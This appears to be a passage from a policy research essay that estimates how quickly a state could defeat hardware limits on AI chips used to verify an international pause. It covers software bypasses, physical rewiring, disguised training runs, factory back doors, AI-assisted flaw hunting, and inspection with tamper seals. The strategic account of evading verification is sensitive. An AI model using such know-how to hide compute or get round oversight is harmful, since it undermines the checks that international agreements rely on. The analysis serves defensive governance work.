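| Software bypass, search starts at the breach and takes as long as the mining limiter lasted | 436 | 1 | 90 | 527 |
| Software bypass, method ready | 0 | 1 | 90 | 91 |
| Physical change, method ready, 200 technicians | 0 | 125 | 90 | 215 |
| Physical change, method ready, 2,000 technicians | 0 | 13 | 90 | 103 |

With preparation, the software case takes 91 days instead of 527, and the limit adds only one day. Having to physically change the chips adds more time, but a state can recover most of it by hiring more people, unless the work depends on a scarce machine. The state could also start computing on each chip as soon as it is unlocked. If the training run can grow as chips are added, the 200 technicians would finish unlocking chips at the same time as the run ends, after about 153 days instead of 215.

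Whether such delays are worth having depends on how much time the other parties need. In Gan's economic model, a country that secretly resumes development needs 12 months to catch up with a paused leader if it starts when the pause begins, but only 5.74 months if it starts two years later. In his example, voluntary cooperation can no longer be sustained once that period falls below 6.89 months, so the shortfall after two years is 1.15 months, or about 35 days. If a chip limit simply added its delay to Gan's period, the delay from the physical change with 200 technicians would more than cover the shortfall, but the delay from the software bypass would not. However, Gan's numbers are illustrative, his model contains no chip limits, and the delay would help only if the state could not also unlock its chips in secret.

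### What a partial limit costs

Some limits would slow a chip without stopping it, as Nvidia's did. The 90-day run would take 180 days at half speed, or about 129 days at 70 percent, the speed that miners first recovered. The state could still finish in 90 days with 200,000 chips at half speed, or about 143,000 at 70 percent.

Extra chips would save a state time only if it already had them when it broke the agreement. According to *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, the fastest expansion of a frontier data centre so far took around four months, and the fastest planned construction of a gigawatt-scale one would take 12 months. A state that started building after the breach would need about 120 days for the building and another 90 for the run, so it would do better to use its existing chips at half speed. If it had built the data centre earlier for permitted work, the limit would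 add expense but no delay. A speed limit therefore needs to be paired with a cap on the number of chips.

Disguising a training run can slow it about as much as a limit on the chips would. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, consider a state that hides a training run by making its chips look as if they are serving a finished model. They suppose that training uses 40 percent of a chip's capacity on average and serving uses 20 percent. Slowing the training to 20 percent would double either the time or the number of chips needed, which they think a determined state might accept.

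Better training methods also shorten the delay. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by about a factor of three each year. At that rate, less than eight months of progress would make up for halved speed, and about four months for a cut to 70 percent. An agreement that also restricted research would presumably slow this progress.

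The loss is even smaller if the state cares more about general research progress than about one run of fixed size. Gan assumes that quadrupling the computing power used for research only doubles its pace. Halving the computing power would then slow research to about 71 percent of its former pace.

### Why an AI limit might fall sooner

Miners stood to gain less than a dollar a day per card from the last step of the unlock. O'Gara and colleagues expect the motives to evade a limit on AI chips to be far stronger, because doing so secretly could bring a large economic or military advantage.

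A state would also start with better tools. Petrie warns that state agencies may already have the equipment and staff for sophisticated physical attacks. Designers have few standards for testing their defences against such an attacker. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, notes that FIPS 140-3, the American standard for security modules, was not written with hostile states explicitly in mind.

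The state may even have taken part in making the chip. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees Part III*, mention speculation that the NSA deliberately put subtle weaknesses into two American encryption standards. If a state put a back door into a chip's design or added one at the factory, every chip would have it before delivery. The state would then need time only for the run itself, not to search for a weakness or unlock the chips.

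AI systems could speed up the search for weaknesses. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* suggests that a violator could use millions of AI systems, each as capable as a human expert, to look for flaws in the verification equipment. It proposes guardrails against such work in AI systems everywhere. The Noahpinion blog post *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* says AI capabilities in cybersecurity double every five months. If that trend continued, they would double about seven times during the working life of a chip that lasted three years.

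Nobody can convert those doublings into days. AI systems would probably help attackers most in finding flaws in firmware and chip logic, and less in cutting and rewiring circuits by hand. Chip designers can use the same systems to find flaws before a chip goes on sale, but they cannot change its circuits afterwards, and attackers can keep trying with newer systems.

### Why it might last longer

Far fewer people own large numbers of AI chips than owned graphics cards. Koopmanschap and Barten report that the research group Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to a named company. Another 1.12 million went to China, and the remaining 3.36 million to smaller or unknown owners. A programmer who unlocked these chips would have few customers, and the largest of them depend on the chipmaker for more chips. The limit would not attract a crowd of competing companies,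 as the mining limiter attracted NiceHash, NebuTech and others. But weaknesses that a crowd would have exposed might then be known only to a state.

Inspectors could also watch the chips. Koopmanschap and Barten favour gathering them in monitored facilities, with cameras and measurements of electricity and network traffic, where the operator can cut the power from a single point. Nobody could have arranged this for millions of gaming computers. But in an open breach, the state can expel the inspectors and keep the power on. Chips outside the facilities are harder to monitor. Satellites reliably find sites that draw more than about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, but may miss smaller ones. A little over ten sites just below that size could hold the 100,000 chips in the example.

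Better design could make unlocking a chip take much longer than two hours. With Petrie's scattered off-switches, an attacker has to disable most of the security blocks on each chip. If that took 500 edits at ten minutes each, one machine would need three and a half days per chip, and 100 machines running without a break would need about nine and a half years to unlock 100,000 chips. The chips would be obsolete long before then. But the ten-minute figure is invented, and Petrie's design is untested.

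An unlocking method for AI chips must also be reliable. When an unlocked mining card crashed, its owner restarted it and lost a few minutes of mining. In a large training run, the chips depend on one another, so one chip's failure can disrupt others. If each of 100,000 unlocked chips failed just once in 30 days, there would be about 139 failures an hour, or one every 26 seconds. O'Gara and colleagues make a similar point about defenders' tamper sensors, which could disrupt training if even a small share gave false alarms. A method that works on ten chips in a laboratory may need much more work before it can support a prohibited training run, and the state cannot easily test it at full scale without being noticed.

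### Why detection may matter more than strength

Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, argues that designers should set a different goal for each kind of attacker. He distinguishes three tiers:

- Commercial companies trying to escape a rule would mostly exploit weak firmware checks or disguise their work. Ansari thinks that existing techniques, such as signed firmware and secure boot, could in principle handle these attacks.
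- Well-funded groups outside government could also attack selected chips physically, for instance by disturbing the voltage while a chip checks its licence. Protection should make evasion cost more than compliance.
- States can dissect and rewire chips in specialised laboratories. Ansari considers it implausible that even they would do this to thousands of chips one by one, and worries more about back doors inserted during manufacture.

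For states, Ansari would accept protections that reveal tampering even if they cannot prevent it. He compares this to the IAEA, which cannot stop a government from misusing nuclear material but can try to ensure that others find out. If a state attacks its own chips, inspectors should be able to find traces of the attack through visits, by dissecting sample chips or by checking a chip register for gaps.

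The invented example shows why this could work better against unlocking than against preparation. Suppose every chip has a seal that always shows when someone has opened it, and inspectors check 50 chips chosen at random. If the state has opened ten chips for research, the inspectors have about one chance in 200 of finding one. After the 200 technicians have spent ten days unlocking chips, 8,000 chips have broken seals, and the inspectors have an over 98 percent chance of finding at least one. The other parties would then learn of the breach with about 205 of the 215 days left.

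A software bypass breaks no physical seal, so inspectors would have to rely on the chips' signed reports about their own firmware, which a good bypass might forge, or on outside measurements such as power use. Even if inspectors noticed the bypass at once, the other parties would have at most 91 days to respond. Moving enforcement from software into hardware can therefore make unlocking both slower and visible.

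NiceHash advertised its unlock to win customers, so Nvidia learned that it had a flaw to repair. A state that broke a limit on AI chips would keep quiet, and the limit's designers might go on believing that it worked. Aarne and Petrie expect national intelligence agencies to partly make up for this secrecy by looking for attempts to evade the rules and reporting them to an international body, as they do with nuclear weapons technology.

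Early detection helps only if the other parties can act on it. Forethought argues that a delay of several days could be too long if AI systems were improving themselves very quickly, because the violator might have finished by then or copied its results elsewhere. A limit that adds four months would matter a great deal in Gan's example and perhaps very little in Forethought's.

### Years to build, and no estimate of how long it would last

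Published estimates of time concern how long it would take to build these limits and get them into enough chips.

| Source | What has to happen | Estimated time |
|---|---|---|
| CNAS | Leading firms develop adequate hardware security | 18 months to 4 years |
| Scher and Thiergart | Engineers add a secure processor and a tamper-proof enclosure to existing chips or servers | 1 to 3 years |
| Scher and Thiergart | Manufacturers make new chips with stronger security and these come to dominate the total stock | 2 to 5 years |
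| Ansari | Development, then sufficiently widespread use | 6 to more than 8 years |

These estimates are not fully independent. Ansari takes both his development time and a further four years for deployment from CNAS, and *AI Security Priorities* repeats CNAS's range. Scher and Thiergart are more optimistic about deployment. Part of the difference may be due to how many of the chips in use must have the limit. Petrie cites an estimate that the computing power of Nvidia's chips in use doubles every ten months. If that growth continued once every new chip had the limit, chips without it would provide a quarter of the total computing power after 20 months and less than 4 percent after four years. A pause that stopped the production of new chips would also stop this decline.

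Governments can impose such limits because a few companies make nearly all advanced chips, but Ansari adds that this leverage may not last. In his pessimistic case it erodes by about 2032, and in his optimistic case it lasts until about 2036. Six to eight years from his April 2026 paper would end between 2032 and 2034.

The mining limiter held for less time than CNAS's shortest estimate of how long a better one would take to build. This is weak evidence of how long the better one would last, because consumer restrictions have lasted anywhere from a day to more than 12 years.

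Nobody seems to have published an expert estimate of how long any of these limits would withstand attack by a state. Petrie's figure of about one year covers only guessing licences for one variant of a single security block. Governments may have made their own estimates and would have good reason to keep them secret.
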